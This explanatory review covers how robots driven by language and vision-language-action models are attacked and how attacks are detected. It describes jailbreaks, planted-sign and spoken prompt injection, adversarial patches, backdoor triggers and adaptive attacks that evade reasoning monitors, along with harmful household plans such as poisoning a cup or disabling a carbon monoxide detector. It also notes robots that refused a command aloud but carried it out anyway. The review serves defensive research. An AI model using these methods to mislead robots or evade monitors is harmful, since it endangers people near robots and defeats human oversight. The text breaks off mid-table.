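# Detecting attacks on robots built on foundation models and raising the alarm

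## How these robots can be attacked and where a detector can sit

A foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Language models, which take and produce text, are the best-known kind; vision-language models also take images. Robotics groups now use both to control robot arms, drones and wheeled or legged machines, so that a person can give an order in ordinary words and the robot can attempt jobs that nobody programmed step by step. This flexibility also makes the robots less secure. A conventional robot accepts structured goals, sensor readings and a fixed set of software commands, while one built on a foundation model may also act on free-form speech, printed signs, retrieved documents and messages from other robots. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an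 attacker who can change this information may not need to touch the motors or the control software.

Attack detection means trying to notice such interference while the robot is running, early enough to stop the robot or call a person. A detector can only measure what the robot's design exposes, and there are two main designs.

### Two robot designs

In one design, a language model (the LLM planner) plans how the robot will carry out an instruction such as "take the mug from the table and put it in the sink". *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into planning, translation, execution and feedback. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene from the robot's perception software, then writes a list of steps: go to the table, grasp the mug, go to the sink, let go. A translation module turns each step into a call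 that the robot's software can run, such as a function that drives to a named place or closes the gripper. The motors carry out the call. The perception software then reports the result to the language model, which moves on to the next step or, if the mug has slipped, revises the plan. The language model never controls a joint directly, and the whole plan is written as text before the robot moves.

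The other design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, in which one network takes the camera image, the instruction and often the robot's proprioception (its measurements of its own joints and position). A visual encoder turns the image into numerical features, a language model combines these with the words, and an action decoder outputs motions, such as moving the hand a little forward and down or closing the gripper. The step "go to the sink" need not appear anywhere in readable form. Each call to the network is a policy query, and many VLAs answer it with an action chunk, a short sequence of motions that the robot carries out before it takes another image. The arm might reach for the mug in one chunk and lift it in a later one. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the time inside a chunk as a visual blind spot, because the network does not respond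 to changes during that time until the next query. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout.

The designs overlap. Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they produce motion, which gives an outside observer something like a plan. Most published attacks and defences for VLAs use OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

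### The classes of attack

A jailbreak is an instruction worded to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. To work on a robot, it must also make the model produce a list of commands that the robot can run. Huang and colleagues note that many jailbreaks written for chatbots fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that do not exist.

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text or speech in what the robot reads, sees or hears, and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a note beside the sink might name a different place for the mug. The camera records the note correctly, but the model wrongly gives it the same authority as the user's instructions.

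An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern that makes a vision model misread the scene. In one set of experiments that Li and colleagues review, small patches in the camera's view lowered task success by up to 100%.

Sensor interference acts on the sensor's signal itself, either by spoofing, which feeds the sensor a false reading, or by jamming, which drowns out the true signal. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, list navigation failure and loss of situational awareness among the dangers.

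A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, together with a trigger that sets it off. The trigger can be a word, an object in the room or a particular starting position of the arm's joints. Without the trigger the robot works normally, so good results in ordinary tests don't show that the model is free of backdoors.

Researchers have studied some of these routes more than others. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve cameras and other sensors, 16 the model and its training data, 15 the user's instruction, and 10 the text and objects in the scene (a study can count under more than one route). Only two concern the robot's memory and other stored context. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure academic attention. A route that has been studied less may be just as dangerous in practice.

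### An early measurement, and a question it left open

In 2024 there was little evidence on how much interference such a robot could tolerate. Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, tested VIMA, a model that turns prompts of mixed text and images into movements of a simulated arm, on four manipulation tasks with 150 scenarios each. They reworded the instructions by paraphrasing them, lengthening them, or replacing adjectives or nouns with synonyms, while trying to keep the meaning. They altered the images by adding blur, noise or a false object, or by shifting, rotating, cropping or warping the picture. On average, reworded instructions lowered the success rate by 19.4 percentage points, and altered images lowered it by 29.1.

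The effects of individual image changes vary widely around the averages. Rotating the picture by at most two degrees cut success on the basic pick-and-place task from 98.7% to 13.3%, whereas heavy random noise left it at 98.0%. Yet on a common index of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the rotated picture scored 0.882 and the noisy one 0.055. A detector that measured only how different an image looks would have flagged the harmless noise and missed the damaging rotation.

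Larger VLAs have since replaced VIMA, and Wu and colleagues made their changes by simple rules, without searching for the wording or pattern that would do most harm. The figures therefore measure fragility more than resistance to a determined attacker. The team also tested a defence in which a GPT-based helper restored the original wording of altered instructions. Success on the basic task was then between 86% and 92%, compared with 66% to 77% in the main experiment without the helper, though the helper had been given examples of the same four kinds of rewording. They did not study detection, but their list of open questions includes methods that identify an attack by verifiable metrics and then alert a human or expert.

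### Detection, robustness and accidental failure

The helper that restored the wording is a robustness measure. It makes the robot work better under attack but raises no alarm, so the owner never learns that somebody has tampered with the instruction. Other robustness measures change the model before it goes into use, for instance by training it on altered images. A detector can leave the model unchanged and add a warning. The two can work together, but research has favoured robustness. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, lists six ways of hardening the model and one guardrail that runs during operation among representative model-level defences.

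Failure detection is closer to attack detection. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that looks for unknown failures of a robot policy during operation, whatever their cause. Liu and colleagues distinguish safety failures from security failures by intent. Overlooking an obstacle is a safety failure if the robot does so by itself and a security failure if an attacker's patch causes it, even if the collision is identical.

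Detecting failures is different from detecting attacks. If the mug is wet and slips, a failure detector should respond but an attack detector should not. If a planted note makes the robot place the mug smoothly in the wrong container, the motion may look competent, so a monitor for hesitation or jerky movement would miss the attack. Many attack detectors measure unfamiliarity, so they also respond to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those used to fit the model or detector. A new lamp in the kitchen can be one. An alarm from such a detector is evidence that something is unusual, which is weaker than evidence of an attacker.

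### Five places for a detector

The earliest place for a detector is at the instruction, before the robot moves. A check there suits both designs and can catch wording typical of jailbreaks and requests that would be harmful anywhere. But it has no access to the scene, and in robotics the harm often depends on the scene. Huang and colleagues observe that "move forward" is safe in an open room but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The check also can't catch a patch, or a backdoor whose trigger is an everyday word. Text that the robot reads from its surroundings needs a separate check, and filtering for malicious language is not enough, because even a politely worded sign should not be allowed to change the user's order.

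A detector on the camera image can find patches, projected light and disturbed frames. It can also compare the image with another source, as *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) does with the robot's joint readings. This makes the attacker's task harder, since a false picture must also agree with a measurement that did not come through the camera. The detector misses anything that looks ordinary, such as a printed sign or a household item that serves as a backdoor trigger, because these are real objects in a correctly recorded picture.

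A detector can sit inside the network and read its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model computes. Activations can reveal the effect of a trigger even when the input looks harmless, and in a VLA they are among the few things anyone can inspect before the model outputs a movement. Reading them requires access to the model's interior, which the makers of closed models may not provide. Interpreting them is even harder. Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a shift in activations reliably implies unsafe behaviour, and a detector fitted to one model may not transfer to another.

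With an LLM planner, the plan is the most convenient place to check for an attack, because software can compare its readable steps with written rules before the robot starts. But a plan that reads correctly can still be wrong in the physical world. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, stress that language leaves out force, friction and timing, and that the same action can be safe in one physical state and hazardous in another. If an attacker has falsified an object's recorded position, the planner can follow the user's order and still send the arm to the wrong place, and a checker that relies on the same record will approve the plan. An attacker can also split a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent. An end-to-end VLA has no plan to check unless it writes out its reasoning.

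The last place a detector can sit is at the robot's motion, the only point that every attack must pass through to cause harm by moving the robot. A check on speed, force or distance from a person works with either design and needs no knowledge of how the attacker got in. But it comes late, and it can reveal little about the robot's purpose, because reaching for the wrong mug looks much like reaching for the right one. SilentDrift, a backdoor attack that Li and colleagues describe in their survey of VLA safety, adds a deviation so gradual that physics-based anomaly checks miss it. A check for dangerous movement also misses an attack that freezes the robot in place.

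### How to measure a detector

A detector outputs a number, the score. An alarm occurs when the score crosses a set limit, the threshold. An alert is the message the alarm sends to a person or another system. In an invented example, testers run 50 rollouts with an attack and 200 without, and count the rollouts with at least one alarm.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacked rollouts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
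| Normal rollouts | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that raise one, here 4 out of 200, or 2% per rollout. A rate of 2% per frame would be much worse, because a rollout can contain hundreds of camera frames and so could produce several false alarms.

Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a random attacked case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. A buyer cannot use it to choose a threshold or predict how many false alarms will follow. An AUROC measured on one robot model also may not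 hold for another. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* tested an older image-based detector against patches and found a high AUROC on one VLA, π0, but a much lower one on OpenVLA.

Detection delay is the time, or the number of policy queries, between the start of an attack and the first alarm. If a patch enters the camera's view at query 12 and the alarm comes at query 15, the delay is three queries. If each query returns a chunk of ten motions, the robot has by then made thirty motions under the attacker's influence. The delay also depends on how fast the detector runs. In their survey of VLA defences, Li and colleagues give rates of roughly one check per second for monitors that reason with large models and about a hundred checks per second for simple limits on motion.

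A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise the alarm late. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of detectors for robot failures, cites a study in which simply counting action chunks gave an AUROC of 1.000. Failed attempts tend to last longer than successful ones, so elapsed time alone can separate them, but usually too late to help. In the same study, controlling for early exposure lowered one progress monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. The same problem can affect tests of attack detectors when the rollouts differ in length.

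The hardest test is an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the attack to avoid it. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examines a monitor that checks whether a VLA's written reasoning agrees with its actions. Against a simple attack that swapped the objects named in the text, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.996 and caught every attacked sample at a 5% false alarm rate. Against an adaptive attack, the AUROC fell to 0.493 and the monitor caught only 1.7% of attacked samples, less than the false alarm rate. Another adaptive version lowered the AUROC to 0.259, so attacked samples usually looked more normal to the monitor than unattacked ones. A detection rate measured only on attacks that weren't designed to avoid the detector is best read as an upper limit.

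A high detection rate, even against adaptive attacks, does not show that a detector is worth having, because a defence that always refuses to act would block every attack and still be useless. Liu and colleagues want evaluations to also report how often the robot still completes normal tasks, how often it stops without cause, how much delay the defence adds and how well the robot recovers.

### How far defences had come by 2026

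Work on defences has grown quickly since Wu and colleagues posed their question. Liu and colleagues count 8 defence studies from 2024, 27 from 2025 and 23 from the first seven and a half months of 2026. Attack studies rose from 5 to 21 to 30 over the same periods. Of the 61 defences in the collection, 46 cover the commands and motions the model outputs, 22 the plan, 20 the sensors, 10 the model's internal reasoning and 8 the user's instruction. Some defences cover more than one of these.

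These totals overstate the progress on attack detection because they include robust training, collision avoidance and monitors for dropped objects or failed grasps. Also, 22 of the 61 studies come from neighbouring fields or deal with mechanisms that might transfer to these robots. Gong and colleagues find that model-level defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection remain limited and often come from text-only systems. Tests of these defences typically record whether the model refuses in words, which does not reliably predict what the arm will do, since some robots have refused a command aloud and carried it out anyway. Li, Yin and colleagues report in their survey of VLA safety that most known attacks have no principled countermeasure and most evaluations take place only in simulation.

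Detectors built specifically for VLAs are still being developed. *TMT* (October 2026) addresses one of the harder cases, detecting backdoors while the robot performs tasks that were not available beforehand.

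## Screening instructions and text the robot reads or hears

An input filter examines text before it reaches the robot's language model and decides whether to let it through. The simplest filters search for suspicious phrases. Others use a trained classifier or a second language model, and some examine the whole conversation. Many of these methods were first developed for chatbots, where the main concern was what the user typed, but a robot takes in text from many more sources.

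### Where the text comes from

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists typed text, text in the camera image, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other agents as routes for planted instructions. Words from all of these routes end up in the model's prompt, where nothing reliably marks which ones carry the owner's authority. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes how this happens with a notice on a counter or a label on an appliance. The perception system reads the words and adds them to the observations it passes to the language model, so a filter that checks only the user's order never receives them.

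Spoken instructions can also carry attacks. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested a simulated wheeled robot that reads or hears an instruction and drives to one of two zones. Its language model received camera text and transcribed speech through the same message. The speech recogniser transcribed one spoken attack with a word error rate of 91.7%, yet the robot obeyed it in 29 of 30 runs. Poor transcription may even help an attack, because it can remove the phrases a filter searches for while leaving the meaning clear enough for the model to act on.

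Sensor readings can also reach the model as text. In a further test, software turned a laser range scanner's readings into a short description of which directions were blocked and added it to the model's standing instructions. When Dorzhiev supplied false readings, the robot turned or stopped as intended in all 90 runs. The study's filter did not inspect these descriptions, and it would probably have missed the false ones anyway because they read just like true ones. Screening here must also check where the data came from and whether another sensor agrees. The attack requires access to the robot's internal messages, so authenticating those messages would prevent it.

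Some robots give the camera image directly to a vision-language model, which leaves no separate text to filter. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a table of fruit, vegetables and baskets with one of 20 misleading notes on it, and asked three models to plan the next movement. The attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The trials tested only the plans, without moving a robot arm.

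To filter such text, the robot needs a separate program that extracts words from images at least as well as the model it protects can read them. This is demanding because most of the vision-language models tested in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) detected more than 80% of the instructions overlaid on images.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three defences: a warning in the prompt to ignore instructions in the scene, a mask over any text in the image, and a separate call that asked the same model whether the plan followed the user's command. All three substantially reduced the attacks' success, but only the separate call produces a verdict that could alert the owner. Masking can also hide text the robot needs to read, such as labels or a wet-floor sign.

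### Pattern rules and trained classifiers

A pattern rule checks whether a piece of text matches a suspicious form. It needs no language model, so it adds very little delay. *SnapGuard* (2026), designed for software agents that browse the web through screenshots, extracts the text from the image and checks it for patterns that suggest it is meant to trigger an action. This covers more wordings than a list of fixed keywords, and a reviewer can trace each alarm to the pattern that caused it. The approach may be harder to use on a robot because many legitimate signs, such as "push", "keep left" or "wash your hands", also call for action.

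A trained classifier learns the difference between safe and unsafe inputs from labelled examples. Few examples of robot jailbreaks exist, and chatbot examples are a poor substitute because an order to drive forward contains nothing that a chatbot filter would normally have learned to reject. *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that existing classifiers did only marginally better than random guessing on robot commands.

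The classifier J-DAPT takes the instruction together with the camera images and labels the pair safe or unsafe. An existing network, CLIP, turns the words and images into numerical features, and a further layer relates the two, so the same words can be labelled differently in different surroundings. J-DAPT is trained on chatbot jailbreaks and ordinary recordings from the robot's own setting, without any robot jailbreaks. Training gives more weight to the chatbot examples that most resemble the robot data, and rescales the chatbot features so that they vary together in the same way as the robot features.

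In tests on driving, a boat and a four-legged robot on a construction site, J-DAPT stopped 98.85% of jailbreaks on average and ran 9.9 times faster than the fastest language-model detector of comparable accuracy. The result is encouraging, but the attackers could change only the user's words, so the tests did not cover planted signs. Also, in the general training data, all the safe examples came from one dataset and all the unsafe ones from another, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell the two datasets apart.

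### A language model as judge

A language model used as a judge can detect a harmful request even if nobody listed its wording in advance. It receives the text, and sometimes the image and the proposed plan, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. This requires another model call, or a longer answer from the model that already controls the robot.

In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to steer a simulated robot towards a red can. They warned the model that its instructions might come from an attacker and had it state with each command whether it had detected an attack. Precision, the share of reported attacks that were real, was 0.94 for openly harmful orders and 0.91 for orders that diverted the robot from its goal. But the model reported only 30% and 32% of these attacks, respectively. The low detection rate for openly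 harmful orders is surprising, since these included commands to drive into an obstacle.

The high precision also depends partly on how many of the instructions in these tests were attacks. The share ranged from 30% to 100%, and at 100% no report can be false. Most instructions to a household robot would be legitimate, so a larger share of its reports would be false.

In simulation, the full set of defences, which included a rule-based check of each movement against the laser scanner's readings, raised the response time from about 5.6 seconds to 6.6 for the openly harmful orders and 7.1 for the diverting ones. In a small trial with a real robot, it added only about 0.06 seconds to responses that took more than six seconds. In both cases the main delay came from using a remote language model to steer.

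### Combining rules with a judge

Dorzhiev's "semantic firewall" for the two-zone robot combines the speed of rules with the flexibility of a judge. The rules match known injection phrases and formatting, and any message that names both zones. A message that matches no rule goes straight to the robot's model. The firewall immediately blocks a message that names both zones, and sends any other match to the judge, a small language model that answers "safe" or "malicious". If the judge fails to answer, the firewall blocks the message.

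Without the firewall, the attacks sent the robot to the wrong zone in 83.5% of runs, averaged over five language models. The firewall blocked all of these known attack patterns, as expected, because its rules had been written with them in mind. The harder test used 19 disguised messages with 30 trials each. In 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%), the message passed the firewall and the robot obeyed it.

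| Outcome | Disguised messages | Trials |
|---|---:|---:|
| The two-zone rule blocked the message | 9 | 270 |
| The judge blocked the message | 5 | 150 |
| The message passed, but the robot kept to its original order | 3 | 90 |
| The message passed and the robot obeyed it in nearly every trial | 2 | 60 |

All 58 successes came from two disguises that matched none of the rules, so the firewall never sent them to the judge, and a better judge would have made no difference. Three more disguises got past the firewall and failed only because the robot's model did not act on them. The firewall therefore missed 5 of the 19 disguises, or 26%. The number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the rules give the same answer to the same message every time, and 30 repetitions reveal little more about them than one.

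The firewall raised no false alarms on 20 benign commands, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate per command is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 20 commands is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the rate. The result is still consistent with a firewall that blocks one benign command in eight, or about six a day for a robot that receives 50 commands daily. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, a tester would need about 300 benign commands without a false alarm.

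Even this calculation assumes that the 20 commands resemble what users normally say, but all 20 were simple orders to go to a single zone. None of them could have triggered the two-zone rule, which produced most of the blocks in the table. An ordinary warehouse request such as "take the box from zone A to zone B" would trigger it. The rule that contributed most to the detection rate is therefore also a likely source of false alarms that this test could not have revealed.

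### Monitors that follow a conversation

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks suspicious alone. Two monitors built for chatbots address this by keeping a record across turns, where a turn is one user message and its reply.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, reduce each turn to 15 possible facts, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim, whether the user is asking the model to continue, and whether the reply gives practical detail or refuses. Fixed text-matching rules extract the facts, without a language model. The monitor then checks them against ten forbidden patterns, four within a single turn and six across two neighbouring turns. One of the patterns is:

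F(*H* ∧ X(*C* ∧ *Q*))

F means "at some turn" and X means "in the next turn". *H* is a harmful aim stated by the user, *C* is a request to continue, and *Q* is a reply that gives substantial help without refusing. The pattern is complete only if all three occur in the right order. Every pattern requires evidence from the reply, so a user's words alone cannot trigger an alarm. The monitor checks each reply before releasing it, and an alarm lists the pattern and the turns responsible.

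On three sets of chatbot conversations, SpecGuard detected 90.7% to 98.4% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 2.8% to 10.7% of the normal conversations. It took an average of 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary processor. It probably has the same weakness as the firewall. The logic that combines the facts is exact, but the facts come from text matching, and an attacker who knows the matchers can look for wordings they miss.

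Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, try to raise the alarm before the model gives in. Their monitor reads the chatbot's internal activations before each reply and converts them into a risk score. It adds up the evidence with a standard statistical method called CUSUM:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here Λₜ is the risk at turn *t*, expressed as log-odds, and κ is its average in harmless conversations. In a harmless conversation the two roughly cancel, so the total *G* stays near zero. If the risk exceeds the average by 1 at every turn and the threshold is 4, the monitor raises the alarm at the fourth turn, though no single turn would have triggered it. When the total is high but still below the threshold, the monitor simulates how the conversation might continue with hostile messages and with harmless ones, and raises the alarm early if the simulated continuations differ enough.

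SafeDream's AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.915, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. On average the alarm came 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. The simulation adds less than 100 milliseconds and runs only in the ambiguous cases. On one benchmark, removing CUSUM made the alarm come earlier, 1.49 turns before the model complied instead of 1.11, but raised the false-alarm rate from 7.9% to 13.8%.

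These figures don't show which of the two monitors is better. Both studies also tested WildGuard, an older chatbot filter, on conversations from SafeMTData, and its false-alarm rate was 19.4% in the SafeDream study but 2.2% in the SpecGuard study. The rate evidently depends heavily on which normal conversations a study uses and how it counts false alarms.

Neither study involved a robot. SpecGuard holds back a reply, and software could hold back an LLM planner's finished plan in the same way. But SpecGuard's patterns match harmful detail in prose, and somebody would have to rewrite them for lists of movements. SafeDream needs access to the model's activations. It learned to recognize compliance from classifiers of harmful text, but a robot can comply with a harmful request by producing a plan that contains no harmful words.

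### Restoring a reworded instruction

The GPT-based helper that Wu and colleagues tested in 2024 tries to restore an instruction's original wording instead of judging the instruction, guided by 30 examples of original and altered wordings. Without an attack, the robot succeeded in 98% of 50 scenarios. With restored instructions, it succeeded in 92% after rewording that lengthened the text, 90% after a simple paraphrase, 88% after changes to adjectives and 86% after changes to nouns. The samples are too small to rank the four kinds of change. The 86%, for example, is 43 successes out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 93%.

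It is debatable whether these rewordings are attacks. One of them changed "Put the red swirl block into the purple container" to "Place the crimson swirling block inside the violet receptacle". An honest user could say that, though the wording is unusual. Wu and colleagues define an attack, without reference to intent, as a small change to the instruction that makes the correct actions least likely. By their own measure, some of the changes were not small. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the altered instructions still carried the same information, the average score on the basic task was 0.793 for simple paraphrases but only 0.093 for changed nouns.

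Intent matters in attack detection, because a filter that raised an alarm at every unusual wording would mostly flag users who have large vocabularies or are speaking a second language. If the robot doesn't understand an instruction, it should restore the wording or ask the user what they meant. Rewording becomes an attack when someone alters the instruction between the user and the robot. The wording itself is poor evidence of this, but comparing the message sent with the message received would show the change.

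### The same sentence in a different room

Even a filter that handled every wording could miss a dangerous order because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the danger often lies outside the words. For example, "Close the drawer" is harmless unless a child's fingers are in it.

Attackers can also keep a robot stopped or distracted with false but plausible warnings, as *AuthGuard-R* describes. A warning that the floor ahead is wet is polite and relevant, and the robot should obey it if it is true, but analyzing the sentence can't determine whether the floor is wet.

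*CHAI* (2025), which used printed signs to mislead drones and driving systems with success rates of up to 93%, concludes that filtering prompts cannot be enough. The robot has to decide whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, its surroundings and its mission. A filter that reads only the words will approve "close the drawer" even if a child is still holding the drawer. J-DAPT partly addresses this by reading the camera images with the instruction, while systems such as RoboGuard and PROTEA check the resulting plan instead.

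## Checking the plan before the robot moves

After the LLM planner has written its list of steps, RoboGuard and PROTEA compare the list with a record of the scene. A plan to close a drawer can fail this check if the record shows a hand inside the drawer, even if the order sounded harmless. To decide whether a plan passes, RoboGuard uses formal logic, while PROTEA uses a second language model.

### How RoboGuard works

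*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard as a guardrail, meaning a check placed around a model without changing the model. Before the robot is used, its owner supplies safety rules in ordinary language and a description of what the robot can do. While the robot runs, perception software keeps a map of the regions and objects it has found and how they connect.

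In the first stage, a language model reads the rules, the description and the map, and works out what the rules mean in this place. "Do not enter dangerous areas" might become a ban on a region that the map labels a building site. The model writes each conclusion as a formula in temporal logic. It never receives the user's order, so a jailbreak in the order cannot reach it.

In the second stage, software checks the plan's safety without a language model. It turns the formulas into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads the plan one action at a time. If the plan breaks a formula, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all and otherwise follows the user's wishes as far as possible.

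Shielding the first model from the user also hides the user's request from it, so it has to forbid every dangerous use of every object on the map in advance. Any action it fails to forbid will pass.

### Temporal logic with two regions

Temporal logic, which SpecGuard's patterns also use, is ordinary logic with a few operators for time. Two more of these are useful for robot plans: G means "at every step" and U means "until". An exclamation mark means "not". RoboGuard's instructions to its language model include this formula:

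G(!goto(region_1))

It says that at every step, the robot must not go to region 1. Suppose region 1 is a building site and region 2 is a storeroom. The automaton for this formula has two states, "safe" and "violated". It starts in "safe" and stays there until it reads goto(region_1), which moves it to "violated". No later action can bring it back. Here is how it reads two invented plans:

| Step | Plan A | State after the step | Plan B | State after the step |
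|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(region_2) | safe | goto(region_2) | safe |
| 2 | inspect(shelf) | safe | goto(region_1) | violated |
| 3 | goto(start) | safe | goto(start) | violated |

The automaton checks each plan's list of steps, so RoboGuard accepts plan A and rejects plan B before the robot moves. The alarm can identify both the formula and the step that broke it. A replacement for plan B could keep the visit to the storeroom and leave out the building site.

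A list of banned commands would have worked just as well in this example. Temporal logic becomes useful when the order of the actions matters, as in this formula:

(!goto(region_2)) U inspect(region_2)

The robot must not enter region 2 until it has inspected the region from outside. A plan that inspects and then enters passes, while a plan with the same two actions in the reverse order fails. In standard temporal logic, U also requires the second event, here the inspection, to happen eventually, so a plan that never goes near region 2 fails too. If the rule was only meant to say "look before you enter", rejecting that plan is a false alarm. Mistakes like this are easy to make, and in RoboGuard a language model writes the formulas.

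### The original tests and the safety theorem

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the planner. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans prompted by jailbreaks that the robot executed from 92.3% to 2.3%. On a real Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded somewhat more often, in 2.5% to 5.2% of cases. With RoboGuard, the robot still completed all of its safe tasks.

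Each check used one query to the language model and about 4,330 tokens, the word fragments that such models process. The formulas were better when the model reasoned through the scene before writing them.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that any plan RoboGuard lets through satisfies the formulas from the first stage. The proof covers every possible plan and every wording of the user's order, which testing could not do. But it does not show that the formulas themselves are right. If the language model's formulas don't forbid the building site, a plan that drives the robot into it and causes harm can still satisfy all of them.

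The theorem also assumes that the map is accurate, so it offers no protection if an attacker has caused the camera to label the building site as the storeroom. Even with a correct map, the formula in the example forbids the command goto(region_1) but would not stop the navigation software from driving the robot through region 1 on the way to region 2, unless the map and the formulas also covered the route.

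### What other groups found

Two studies from October 2026 tested RoboGuard independently, and both found more misses than the original tests had.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, used the original study's 70 harmful behaviours and the same model, GPT-4o. Four attacks (5.7%) succeeded. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%, so this doesn't contradict the original 2.3%. Seven attacks succeeded when the attacker could see RoboGuard's rules, formulas and verdicts after each attempt and adjust the prompt. Seven also succeeded without this information when the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced GPT-4o.

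The same group wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which hid one harmful request among several harmless ones. RoboGuard let 9 of these attacks through. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to a wrong or incomplete formula, not to the automaton. One instruction asked the robot to leave an oven running with its door open. The language model had written G(!switchoff(oven)), which forbids turning the oven off, but the danger was in turning it on.

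Another case involved a carbon monoxide detector. The formulas forbade switching it off but not removing it from its outlet, which disables it just as effectively. They even required the detector to end up on a closet shelf, where the attacker wanted it. That requirement is hard to explain if the model that wrote the formulas never saw the attacker's words, so the re-implementation may not have shielded the model completely.

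RoboGuard also handled only 16.5% of the longer instructions correctly, where a correct result usually meant completing every harmless part and nothing harmful. That rate is low for a system designed to preserve as much of the user's order as the rules allow.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, moved the test from navigation to a simulated household. They disguised 300 dangerous instructions with five kinds of jailbreak and again used GPT-4o as the planner. RoboGuard reduced the share of attacks that ended in harm in the simulator from 47.7% without a guardrail to 23.9%, which is useful but far from the drop to 2.3% in the original simulation. A likely reason is that a household offers many more ways to do harm, including fire, electric shock and poisoning, and the first stage has to account for all of them.

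Wang and colleagues report that RoboGuard did not intervene in 82% of the attacks. Yet harm fell by 24 percentage points, more than interventions in the other 18% could have prevented. They attribute the low harm rate to replanning. Their count may treat a plan that RoboGuard rejected and then replaced as one that passed. If so, the 82% overstates how often RoboGuard missed an attack, and the harm rate is the more reliable figure.

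### How PROTEA judges each step

RoboGuard needs someone to write its safety rules and a language model to translate them correctly. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) avoids both requirements by asking a language model directly whether a plan is malicious. The paper identifies two reasons why this is difficult: a home contains hundreds of objects, most of them irrelevant to the plan, and the harmful actions may be far apart. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it, with many harmless steps in between.

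PROTEA first removes from the scene description every object that the plan doesn't involve. It then checks the plan one action at a time. The judge receives the current action, the list of valid actions, the state of the remaining objects and a history of earlier steps, and labels the action "malicious" or "not malicious". If the action passes, a second call to a language model predicts how it will change the scene, and PROTEA stores the result in its memory. By the time the robot serves the coffee, the memory should show that the cup contains bleach. If the judge labels an action malicious, PROTEA stops the plan and gives an explanation. The planner can then try again with extra constraints.

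To test this, Altaweel and colleagues built HarmPlan, a dataset of benign and malicious household plans. They chose 750 ordinary plans from VirtualHome, a household simulator, and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. Fifty of these are direct, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on. The other 41 unfold over 6 to 13 actions, such as pouring detergent into a glass and then into a coffee maker. The harms are fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, poisoning, and the loss of important items.

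HarmPlan has three levels of difficulty. In easy plans, the harmful actions are grouped together at the start or the end. In medium plans, two to four benign steps separate them, and in hard plans, at least five steps do. The team ran the finished plans in the simulator to confirm that a robot could carry them out.

Altaweel and colleagues compared PROTEA with a simple method that gives the judge the whole plan and the full scene description at once. The table shows the results for six judge models.

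| Judge model | Detection rate, whole plan at once | Precision, whole plan at once | Detection rate, PROTEA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
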